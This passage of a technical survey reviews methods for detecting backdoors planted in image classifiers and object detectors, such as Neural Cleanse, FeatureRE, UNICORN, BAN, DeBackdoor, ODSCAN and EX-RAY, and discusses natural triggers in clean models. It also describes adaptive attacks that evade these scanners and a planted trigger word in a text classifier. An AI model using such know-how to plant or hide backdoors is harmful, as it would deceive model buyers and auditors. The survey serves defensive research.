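Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested eight backdoor attacks in *UNICORN*, and only one of them stamps a patch on the image. The others overlay a faint picture or a pattern of stripes, apply one of three Instagram filters, bend the image slightly (WaNet) or reduce the number of colour levels (BppAttack). Input-aware attacks use a second network to produce a different trigger for each image.

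Neural Cleanse can represent some of these triggers with its mask and pattern, but only by using a large mask. For example, a filter that halves the brightness of every pixel is equivalent to a black pattern with a mask value of 0.5 at every pixel. On a 32-by-32 image, that mask has a norm of 512, whereas the median mask norm across labels in the traffic-sign model described earlier was about 64. The penalty on mask size pushes the search away from such a large mask, and the outlier test would ignore it even if the search found it.

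A warp does not fit the formula in Neural Cleanse, which applies the same pattern to every image. Warping moves parts of the image around, so each new pixel value depends on the neighbouring pixels. The search then fails or returns some other pattern that forces the label.

### Scanners tuned to one attack

*BEAGLE* shows how badly a scanner can do on an attack it was not designed for. For each of five kinds of backdoor, the researchers tested each scanner on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models and measured the share it classified correctly. Guessing would give about 0.5.

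| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ABS, filter version | Scanners built by BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal patch | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Label-specific patch | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Nashville filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Toaster filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| WaNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The filter version of ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a linear formula for recolouring pixels, and searches for the formula's coefficients. This works for Instagram's Nashville filter, which simply changes the values in a colour channel, but not for the Toaster filter. On one WaNet model, the recolouring ABS found worked on only 20% of images. Neural Cleanse found a pattern for the same model, but it was so large that it could have been a natural feature of the target class.

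Scanner developers usually respond by writing one search for each known attack and flagging a model if any search succeeds. This suited the TrojAI competition because the organisers announced the types, sizes and possible positions of the triggers before each round, but someone buying a model does not get this information.

BEAGLE's own scanners start from evidence of an attack, in the form of about ten triggered images. The program separates each into a clean image and a trigger, groups the triggers by type, and builds a search for each type. The search is necessary because a trigger from one model seldom works on another. When the researchers stamped the recovered triggers on images and fed those images to the other models, accuracy was 0.83 for the Nashville filter but only 0.60 for universal patches. The method is useful once somebody has caught an attack, but it can't protect the first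 victim of a new one.

### FeatureRE: a search among the network's features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* introduces FeatureRE, a method that looks for what different triggers have in common inside the network. If a trigger works on any image, some neurons in an inner layer must be able to force the target label regardless of the other neurons' values.

Suppose the layer had three neurons and the trigger set the third to 5. One image with the trigger might give the values (1, 2, 5) and another (7, 0, 5). Both points lie on the plane where the third value is 5, and the network outputs the target label everywhere on that plane. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the equivalent is a hyperplane. The researchers examined CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor and selected the 3% of neurons most important to the trigger. Those neurons took similar values on most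 triggered images but not on clean ones.

The method splits the network at its last convolutional layer into A, which turns an image into features, and B, which turns features into a label. It then trains a separate network F that can alter the image in any way, and looks for the F and the feature mask m that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t,\; B((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot\Delta)\big)$$

This is the Neural Cleanse formula applied to features instead of pixels. The pattern Δ is not free, however. It is the average of the masked features that the altered images F(x) produce, so it has to correspond to something an attacker could do to a picture. Three limits apply:

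$$\lVert F(x)-x\rVert \le 0.15,\qquad \mathrm{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le 0.25,\qquad \lVert m\rVert\le 5\%$$

In FeatureRE's search, each altered image must stay close to its original, the altered images must have similar values on the masked features (which keeps them near one hyperplane), and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the alteration it finds makes the network give more than 80% of images the same label, without comparing labels with one another.

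On CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack, FeatureRE classified 98% of models correctly for BadNets patches (compared with 100% for K-Arm), 93% for filters (K-Arm 50%), 93% for WaNet (K-Arm 73%) and 95% for an input-aware attack (K-Arm 55%). FeatureRE scored 90% against WaNet on both handwritten digits and traffic signs, though each test used only 20 models.

An attacker who knows the method can train the network to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. When the researchers tried this, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%. A buyer would notice the lower accuracy only if they knew what a good model should score.

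### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is small

A trigger that covers the whole image may be small when the image is written in another form. Stripes across a photograph change every pixel, but if the photograph is a list of frequencies, the stripes change only a few entries. UNICORN searches for a suitable form along with the mask and pattern. A network P converts the image, the program stamps the trigger, and a network Q converts the result back:

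$$\tilde{x} = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

If P and Q do nothing, this is Neural Cleanse again. The search adjusts P, Q, m and Δ together to minimise the cross-entropy for the target label, under four constraints:

- Converting an image and converting it back must leave it almost unchanged.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image.
- The stamped image must look like the original, with an SSIM similarity score above 0.85.
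- The trigger's features must force the target label even when all the other features come from a different clean image.

The program applies a heavy penalty for a constraint only while the current solution breaks it.

The method depends on the last constraint, which uses the same idea as FeatureRE's hyperplane. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed the constraint in tests on one architecture, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65%. But adding it to Neural Cleanse raised detection accuracy on a filter attack only from 52.5% to 55%. The search also needs P and Q, because without them it cannot represent a filter as a small trigger.

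UNICORN correctly classified 95% of CIFAR-10 models for patch triggers, 97.5% for an Instagram filter and 92.5% for WaNet, in groups of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. It adjusts two networks as well as a mask and a pattern, and took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

Searching among features also helps when a trigger has two parts. In models that answer questions about pictures, a backdoor may need both a patch in the picture and certain words in the question. TIJO searches for both together, and looks for the visual part among the features of the model's object detector instead of among pixels. On these two-part backdoors, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

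### BTI-DBF and BAN: separating the features first

BTI-DBF avoids the loop over labels by starting with normal behaviour. Let g be the part of the network that extracts features and h its final layer. The method looks for a feature mask m that minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\,h(m\odot g(x))\big)-\ell\big(y,\,h((1-m)\odot g(x))\big)$$

where y is the true label. The features inside the mask should classify clean images correctly, and those outside should get them wrong. BTI-DBF then trains a generator that alters images so that the features inside the mask hardly move and the others move as far as possible. No target label appears in either step.

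Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that this objective does not limit the size of the mask, so the search can put nearly every feature inside it. On a BadNets model the mask had a norm of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The few features left outside classified images badly, as the objective requires, but only because they carried so little information. Their loss was 2.17, close to the loss of about 2.3 from guessing evenly among ten classes. In tests on 20 models per attack, BTI-DBF detected all the BppAttack models and 19 of the input-aware ones, but only five with BadNets patches and none with blended triggers. After Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the mask's size, it detected at least 18 of 20 for every attack.

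Their own method, BAN, keeps the corrected mask but replaces the generator with a disturbance of the network's weights. It multiplies each weight w and bias b by a number close to one, and chooses those numbers to do as much damage as possible on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\;\ell\big(y,\,f(x;\,(1+\delta)w,\,(1+\xi)b)\big)$$

with δ and ξ held below a small limit. A clean network disturbed in this way makes scattered mistakes. In a backdoored one, the disturbance also excites the neurons that lead to the target label, so the mistakes pile up there. BAN then passes only the features outside the mask to the final layer, which strengthens the effect, and reports a backdoor if the wrong answers concentrate on one label. On CIFAR-10 it took 56 seconds per model, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. Unlike the other methods, it does not produce a trigger for the defender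 to examine.

### The price of a wider search

Relaxing a limit on the search lets more patterns count as triggers, and clean models contain some of them. This happened with FeatureRE when the limit on how far F could alter an image was raised. At a limit of 0.05, the method caught 18 of 20 backdoored models and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. At 0.35, it caught all 20 backdoored models but also flagged three clean ones.

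Xu and colleagues compared the methods on larger groups of models. The table sums their results across three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, and each row gives the number of models flagged out of 60. BTI-DBF refers to the corrected version.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
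| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

UNICORN found far more of the unusual triggers than Neural Cleanse but flagged a third of the clean models. Xu and colleagues report average accuracies of 79% for UNICORN and 61% for Neural Cleanse, but they tested five backdoored models for every clean one, so false alarms had little effect on these averages. Neural Cleanse did better than FeatureRE and UNICORN on patches and blended pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that simple triggers leave weaker traces in the network's inner features, and that the newer methods' constraints favour strong traces.

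These figures are worse than those the inventors reported. On the same dataset and architecture, UNICORN flagged one of 20 clean models in its original tests and six of 20 here. Rival researchers may tune a method less carefully than its inventors, but most buyers will too. BAN's perfect record on clean models comes from its inventors' tests, so it also needs outside testing.

### DeBackdoor: searching one template at a time

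The methods above all need the model's weights. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender can only run the model and read its output probabilities. It lists the kinds of trigger an attacker might use and searches for each kind separately. The search for a patch varies its position, shape, size and colours, while the search for a WaNet trigger varies the numbers in a small grid that controls how the image bends.

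Without gradients, the search has to try a change and see whether it helps. The success rate is a poor guide, because most small improvements do not change any image's label. Popovic and colleagues therefore smooth it. For each stamped image, let d be the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. The score is the average of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda d}}$$

over the images. With λ at 10, an image where the target trails by 0.4 contributes 0.02, and one where it trails by 0.2 contributes 0.12. Both count as failures in the ordinary success rate, but the smoothed score shows that the second is closer.

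The program searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a random change. It keeps any change that raises the score, and early on it also keeps many that lower it, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

DeBackdoor separated backdoored from clean models perfectly (a ROC-AUC of 1.00) for WaNet and for LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each image. The tests covered three datasets and included backdoors that send each class to a different label. Popovic and colleagues explain that training a network on tailored triggers also teaches it some fixed ones, which DeBackdoor can find. DeBackdoor also beat all 39 entries in a public contest on detecting patch and blended-picture triggers. Its one weak result in the contest was a ROC-AUC of 0.90 for patches on handwritten digits, where patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels were large enough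 to redraw the digit and so change even a clean model's answer.

The perfect scores depend on having the right template. For WaNet, the program used the attack's bending formula and took the range of grid sizes from the paper that introduced the attack. *BEAGLE* warns that a defender may not have this kind of advance knowledge. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BAN need less of it, but they need the weights. Popovic and colleagues do not include these methods in their comparisons. Yang and colleagues' 2025 search penalty, described earlier, does not extend existing searches to new kinds of trigger.

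### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. A trigger might change the label of only one object. The detector also generates many candidate boxes that it discards before producing its final output, and the trigger could affect any of them. A search therefore has to consider which object is the victim, which label is the target, where the trigger goes and which boxes should change. In one TrojAI round, Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the limit was ten minutes.

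ODSCAN, which Reese and colleagues describe, finishes in a few hundred seconds. It first uses clean images to pick the few victim-target pairs that look most likely. For each pair, it places a trial patch near a victim object and adjusts it to give every candidate box the target label. After a few steps, some boxes show unusually high confidence in that label. The search continues with only those boxes, updating the selection as it goes.

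ODSCAN looks only for patches, on the grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but cannot easily apply an image filter to a real scene. The patch's shape matters because attackers can train a detector to ignore anything but the exact trigger. ODSCAN therefore describes the patch with a smooth function that always gives a polygon, so gradient descent can change the patch's shape but cannot spread the trigger over the whole image.

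The patch ODSCAN recovers often works on only 50% to 70% of images, and ordinary adversarial patches can exceed 50% on clean detectors. Success rate alone is not enough to distinguish a trigger from an adversarial patch, so the final check also uses the confidence of the individual boxes. On 594 TrojAI models, 304 of them clean, ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 0.94. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 0.61.

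Those results depend on the trigger affecting particular objects. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ODSCAN on backdoors that affect the whole scene by making every object vanish, giving every object the same wrong label, or filling the image with objects that are not there. ODSCAN classified all 288 models as clean, although 216 had backdoors. These attacks have no particular victim class, and some have no target either, so the step that picks likely pairs of victim and target classes has no such pair to find. ODSCAN's search also assumed a patch of one solid colour, whereas some triggers had patterns such as a chessboard. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 did not help.

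Their alternative, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images instead of searching for a trigger. It counts how often each label appears among the candidate boxes and compares the proportions with those in the training data. If people made up 30% of the labelled objects in training, they should make up roughly 30% of a clean detector's candidates. Training on a backdoor tends to change these proportions. DistScan classified 97% of the models correctly on average, but the researchers chose its thresholds to give the highest accuracy on those same models. In a further test with 360 models, which added other attacks and architectures, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. The defender also has to know how common each class was in the training data, which a supplier may not disclose or may misreport.

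## Why clean models also yield small triggers

Small patterns can force a label in a clean model because some classes look alike except for one small feature, and because some features predict a label so well in the training data that the network relies on them too heavily.

### Classes that differ by a small feature

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, examined a clean ImageNet classifier from a public library. They found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made the classifier label hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. With the patch in the top left corner, the classifier mislabelled 78% of hummingbird photographs. When enlarged, the patch appears to show a junco's eyes and beak. It would cover about 1.2% of a standard 224-by-224 image, roughly the same share as the white squares in the first Neural Cleanse tests.

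The size bound behind Neural Cleanse has a counterpart for similar classes in a clean model. Suppose images of class v and class t match everywhere except in a small region D. If the model labels both classes correctly, then overwriting D with the target's version turns an image of v into an image of t, and the label changes. So

$$\delta_{v \to t} \le |D_{v,t}|$$

This inequality is not in the EX-RAY paper. It implies that better training does not remove the problem, because the bound follows from the model's accuracy.

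The second round of the TrojAI competition had many such classes. Its images showed synthetic traffic signs, usually a shape with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto street scenes. In clean model 123, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in their small central symbols. ABS, the scanner that starts from a suspicious neuron, searched for a pattern that made the model classify one sign as the other, and found something resembling the second sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. A model with 25 labels has 600 ordered pairs of classes, and one similar pair is enough for a false alarm.

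Liu and colleagues add that almost any two classes have a natural trigger at some size. If a picture from another class covers 80% of an image, the model will very probably give that class's label.

### Features that predict a label too well

A natural trigger can also work on images that look nothing like the target class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give the example of an attacker who adds a small tennis ball to a picture of something else, which makes an ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". They count the deer antlers that ABS recovered from CIFAR-10 models as the same kind of feature. A network learns to treat these features as decisive because they rarely appear with any other label in the training data.

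The feature can be part of the object's usual surroundings. Reese and colleagues mention models that associate cows with grass, and describe a hypothetical classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate playing fields with schools. Someone who wanted to hide a military base from this classifier could build a football pitch there.

Language models have similar weak points. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean classifier's output from positive to negative 90% of the time. Li and colleagues note that a search for planted phrases has to exclude words that naturally go with the target response.

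To test whether the data causes natural triggers, Tao, Wang and colleagues built patterns that worked on three clean CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on other models trained on the same data. Most worked on more than 70% of images, even though the networks had different architectures. The weakest, a change of image style, succeeded about half the time on three of the networks, where guessing would give 10%. Changing the architecture or the training procedure mattered less. The test probably overstates how much the models share, because requiring a pattern to work on three models selects for patterns that transfer. But the patterns would not have transferred if each network's natural triggers were accidents of its own training.

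Reese and colleagues looked for shortcuts directly. They trained a network on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site, such as airports and hospitals, and compared its error rates on images of the same kind of site taken under different conditions. Their score is

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of images, n and n′ are the sizes of the groups, and p* is the error rate of both groups together. Error rates of 30% and 20% give a score of 3.3 with 400 images in each group, but only 1.0 with 40, where the difference could easily be chance.

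For military facilities, images taken between eight and nine in the morning scored −14.3 compared with those from the rest of the day. The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which exaggerates the effect, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a score this large. The score is weaker evidence of a natural trigger, because it shows that errors vary with the time of day but not that anyone could use the time to force a chosen label. The calculation also assumes that time, location and cloud cover are independent, which the researchers admit is a strong assumption. They have not yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

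Wang, Ding and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *Training with More Confidence*. In their account, a backdoored network gives the target label to the whole flat surface on which the stamped images lie. This surface resembles FeatureRE's hyperplane, but it is in the space of possible images. They argue that clean networks can form such flat regions too, because the usual activation functions consist of straight pieces. ReLU, for example, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron whose input is almost always positive acts as a linear function.

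NONE is a training method based on this idea. It finds neurons that are active for nearly all inputs, discards training images that activate them unusually strongly, resets those neurons and resumes training. On models with planted triggers, it cut the triggers' average success rate from 93% to 2%. On four clean models trained without NONE, natural triggers had success rates between 54% and 88%, averaged over trigger sizes from 2% to 12% of the image. NONE lowered the average across the four models from 71% to 41%, and one model lost nine percentage points of accuracy. If flat regions were the main cause of both kinds of trigger, NONE should have worked about as well on both. Since natural triggers still succeeded 41% of the time, much of their strength seems to come from useful features, which training cannot discard without making the model worse.

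### Size limits and false alarms

Natural triggers matter more when some planted triggers are as large or larger, as in TrojAI's second round. Among the 276 models with polygon triggers in that round, the planted triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, equivalent to squares about 9 and 57 pixels wide.

ABS needs a limit on the size of the patterns it accepts. A low limit can miss the larger planted triggers. A limit of 3,200 pixels covers all of them, but it also admits every natural trigger up to that size. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, the number of clean models falsely flagged rose steeply, to more than 400 of 552. They estimate that up to 40% of the clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Neural Cleanse also raised many false alarms, flagging 332 of the 552 clean models while catching only 180 of 252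 backdoored ones.

The table gives ABS's results for patch searches in three TrojAI rounds and for smaller groups of models with large triggers made from natural images or hidden in the training data.

| Models | Size limit (pixels) | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 900 | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,600 | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 |
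| TrojAI round 4 | 1,200 | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 |
| CIFAR-10, reflections | 256 | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, combined objects | 600 | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| ImageNet, hidden triggers | 4,000 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 |

A limit of 600 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image lets the search overwrite 59% of the picture, so it is no surprise that all 20 clean models failed. The backdoor in that row activates when features of a car and an airplane appear together, and a scanner that accepts only small patterns misses it.

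Round 4 also had fewer clean images: the organisers supplied only two to five, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. With so few images, a search can easily find a pattern that makes the model misclassify all of them but hardly any others. Such a pattern is not a natural trigger, and testing it on more clean images would show that it fails on them.

In round 3, the organisers tried to suppress natural triggers with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist such changes. This seems to have helped, because ABS flagged about 40% of clean models in both rounds 2 and 3, even though its size limit was nearly twice as large in round 3.

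### Clean models that most teams misjudged

One scanner's false alarms may reflect its own design, so Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry in a round and identified the clean models that at least half of the teams had classified as backdoored. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models. The highest counts were 36 of 252 in round 5 and 22 of 216 in round 9.

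In round 2, the evaluators found that only two of 72 clean models fooled half of the best entries, whereas ABS flagged 218 of 552. These counts measure different things, because ABS is a single scanner and was deliberately set to catch nearly every backdoor. Some teams did not search for triggers at all, and others had ways of discarding natural ones. A natural trigger can therefore mislead a trigger search without fooling every kind of detector.

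The evaluators then asked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. For each training setting, they compared the misjudged group with 10,000 random groups of the same size from the same round. They counted a setting as significant if the misjudged group was more unusual than 95% of the random ones.

In round 4, the only statistically significant setting was the strength of adversarial training, measured by the largest change to an image that the training guards against. Most of the six misjudged models had the highest strength available, but six is a small sample, and a test at the 95% level will flag one setting in 20 by chance. Round 5 is better evidence because it had 36 misjudged models, and these also tended to have stronger adversarial training. However, many models with equally strong training were judged correctly.

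Adversarial training was supposed to suppress natural triggers, yet more of it made clean models harder to judge. In these models, it mainly guards against slight changes spread over the whole input, whereas a patch makes large changes to a small area. That may explain why the training gives limited protection, but not why more of it should make the problem worse. Reese and colleagues leave the cause open. Adversarial training might reduce false alarms for one scanner between rounds and still, at its strongest, produce models that confuse most teams.

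Training data also mattered. Half of the misjudged models in round 5 had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews, and rounds 6 and 9 showed a similar pattern. The reviews may contain strong shortcuts, or the detectors may have coped badly with models trained on unusual data, as the detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* did when the learning rate was unusual. A misjudgment therefore doesn't prove that a model has a natural trigger, and the evaluators call these models only candidates.

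### Optimised patches in round 11

A more direct test is to attack clean and backdoored models in the same way and compare the results. Reese and colleagues did this with round 11, whose models classified traffic signs in 256-by-256-pixel images. They optimised patches to make each model give a consistent wrong answer, and put the stamped images through the same processing as the training images, including effects such as rain and fog.

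Some patches went in the top right corner of the background and were 48, 32 or 16 pixels wide. Others went on the sign and covered 50% to 75%, 35% to 50%, or 5% to 15% of it. The smallest patches on the sign closely matched the polygon triggers the organisers had planted. The team ran each attack five times per model, with different starting points and a randomly chosen victim class.

The largest background patches worked well on nearly all models, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. The smallest background patches usually worked on less than 20% of images. Clean and backdoored models gave similar results for most sizes, but with the smallest patches on the sign, only backdoored models had success rates above 80%.

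Many of these highly successful patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Of those that started from a victim class of the backdoor, 73% led to the attacker's target label. One patch on a sign reproduced the effect of a planted image filter. The team then excluded all patches that shared a victim or target label with a planted trigger. Among the remaining patches, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, and no patch of the planted kind exceeded 80%. The planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time.

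The content of the patch mattered too. Black patches and random noise had no effect when placed in the background. On the sign, a black patch sometimes changed the label, presumably by hiding part of the sign, but optimised patches always did better.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are in effect a different class of attack, and that natural triggers were not distorting the programme's scores. This is convincing for round 11 but may not extend much further. Only one of the 108 clean models in that round had been mistaken for a trojaned model by half of the teams, so this was one of the rounds where natural triggers were least likely to cause false alarms. The test also used only a few random victim classes per model. A scanner that searches every pair of classes and keeps the best result will find stronger natural triggers than an attack on a random class.

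The 80% ceiling does not hold for clean models in general. In a clean VGG16 network, Tao, Wang and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made the network assign one label to 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The patch covered 0.9% of each image, whereas the planted trigger they compared it with covered 4.6%.

### A false alarm or a real weakness?

Researchers disagree about what a scanner should report when it finds a patch like that. Wang and colleagues regard the extra labels that Neural Cleanse flags as useful warnings. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues count them as errors. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which people expect to raise few false warnings, and argue that nobody should blame a model's maker because two birds look alike.

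Liu and colleagues also think that users should reject a model with a planted backdoor because it is malicious, whereas a model with a natural trigger may be perfectly usable if its users know which classes it tends to confuse. They therefore suggest that publishers release measures of class similarity with their models.

Retraining also affects the two kinds of trigger differently. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patterns a scanner had found, then searched again. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. In the clean models, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Ten models are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that natural triggers depend on features the model needs.

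Tao, Wang and colleagues reject the distinction. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous whether a programmer made a mistake or planted them on purpose. Under their definition, a model f has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a transformation g that meets three conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le\eta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x)),y_t)\big]\le\tau,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(g(x)),h(x))\big]\le\gamma$$

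Here h is the label a person would give, and η, τ and γ are small limits. The model must be accurate on ordinary images, it must give transformed images the target label, and people must still see the original object in them. The definition does not depend on the model's history, and it covers more than the faint universal perturbations described earlier.

Researchers searched 56 clean models for natural counterparts to a wide range of published backdoor attacks, including patches, blended pictures and filters. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS 53 and an improved pixel-level search 65. Much of the gap arises because these scanners looked only for patches.

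The third condition is hard to check because no program can replace a person's judgement, so Tao, Wang and colleagues limit the size of the change instead, using the size of the corresponding planted attack as the standard. Some doubtful cases still pass. One attack replaces half of the image with half of a picture from another class, and its natural version worked 99.95% of the time on average in the CIFAR-10 models. A person might well assign such an image to the other class too. The octagonal signs raise the same question, because a sign that carries another sign's symbol arguably is that other sign. The junco patch is a clearer error, since the hummingbird remains in full view.

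Natural triggers can be dangerous even when the original object is obvious. Wang, Ding and colleagues regard both kinds as severe threats, because an attacker can find a natural trigger with the same search that a defender uses. The attacker may not need the exact model, since patterns carried over well between networks trained on CIFAR-10. Common defences may not stop the attack either. Tao, Wang and colleagues tested STRIP, which blends each incoming image with clean ones and rejects it if the model's answer hardly changes. Against universal natural patches, STRIP let through at least 20% of the stamped images on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Retraining one CIFAR-10 model against natural patches worked better, reducing their success rate from 95% to 27%, though the model's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

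The TrojAI evaluators take a position between these two. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" in their studies of image models, because "trojan" implies that someone intended harm. They keep the original labels for scoring, so a scanner that flags a clean model is marked wrong even if it has found a working patch. But they warn that natural vulnerabilities can reach worrying success rates, and suggest that backdoor scanners could also help find ordinary safety flaws.

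Their scoring rule makes sense for a buyer. If all 56 clean models have a natural trigger, a buyer can't tell from finding one whether the supplier is honest, and rejecting every model that has one would leave none. But a natural trigger is a real weakness in a model deployed where strangers can hold objects in front of its camera, and it matters little who caused it.

It may even be impossible to tell from a model whether an attacker planted its trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish such a trigger from an ordinary feature. Their argument concerns poisoned training sets, but it applies equally to finished models, because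 the training data and the resulting model would have been identical if the cats had worn the same hats when photographed.

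## Tests that separate planted triggers from natural ones

Any test that separates planted triggers from ordinary features has to assume something about attackers. EX-RAY, which Liu and colleagues built as an add-on for scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse, assumes that a natural trigger relies on the features that already distinguish the victim class from the target class, such as the symbols on two otherwise identical signs, and that a planted trigger relies on something else.

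### Swapping features between classes

EX-RAY first identifies the features the network uses to tell the two classes apart, by finding those that, when swapped between the classes, also swap the labels. The later conference version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of two people whose faces differ only in the nose. If someone swaps the noses in their photographs, a face recognition model swaps the names. Swapping the mouths as well makes no further difference, so the mouths don't count as distinguishing features.

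The swap takes place inside the network. Objects appear in different positions in different photographs, so exchanging pixels would mix unrelated parts of the two images. Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and h the rest. The output of g is a stack of feature maps, each giving the strength of one learned feature at every position in the image. The mask M has one value per feature map: 0 keeps the map, 1 replaces it with the other image's map, and a value in between blends the two. For a victim image $x_v$ and a target image $x_t$, with labels v and t, the search looks for the smallest M such that

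$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v) + M\odot g(x_t)\big) = t$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_t) + M\odot g(x_v)\big) = v$$

The two conditions are that putting target features into the victim image produces the target label, and that putting victim features into the target image produces the victim label.

To find this mask by gradient descent, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_i M_i + w_1 \ell_1 + w_2 \ell_2$$

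where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the cross-entropy losses for the two conditions. Each weight w is large while its loss is above a threshold and small once the loss falls below it. If shrinking the mask breaks one of the swaps, the search therefore repairs the swap before shrinking the mask further. It starts with every value of M at 1, which exchanges all the features and so has to exchange the labels.

The mask should work for the two classes in general, not just for one pair of images. Ten images of each class make 100 possible pairs, so EX-RAY saves time by randomly matching the two sets into ten pairs.

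The second condition is necessary because a natural trigger can work by hiding a feature of the victim class without adding one from the target class. Liu and colleagues applied only the first condition to a clean model from TrojAI's third round. The mask for the two classes and the mask for the recovered trigger shared only one entry, so the trigger looked planted. With both conditions, the masks overlapped much more.

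### The decision rule

EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, from victim and target images. It computes another, M₂, from victim images and the same images stamped with the recovered trigger. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\, M_{2,i}) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

The left side measures the overlap between the masks. With β at its default of 0.8, the overlap has to exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

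Suppose the layer has five feature maps and M₁ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 1), which adds up to 2.5. A trigger with the mask (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.8) has a mask total of 2.3, and its overlap with M₁ is also 2.3. This is more than the required 1.84, so EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. A trigger with the mask (0, 1, 0.5, 1, 0) has an overlap of only 0.5, which is less than the required 2.0, so EX-RAY treats it as planted.

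With few clean images and an imperfect search, even a natural trigger can produce two masks that look different. EX-RAY therefore also checks whether each mask works in place of the other. It uses M₂ to swap features between victim and target images, and M₁ to swap them between clean and stamped victim images. If the swaps in both directions give the intended labels on more than 80% of images, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies the model as clean if all the recovered triggers are natural.

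In clean model 123, the one with two blue octagons, the masks for the classes and for the trigger had a lot in common. Backdoored model 7, from the same round, had a purple polygon as its trigger, and its two masks had little in common.

Simpler comparisons failed to separate these two models. A natural trigger adds features of the target class, so images stamped with one should have feature maps closer to those of real target images than images stamped with a planted trigger do. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the average feature maps of stamped images and real target images. Contrary to this expectation, the distance was larger in the clean model (0.74) than in the backdoored one (0.59).

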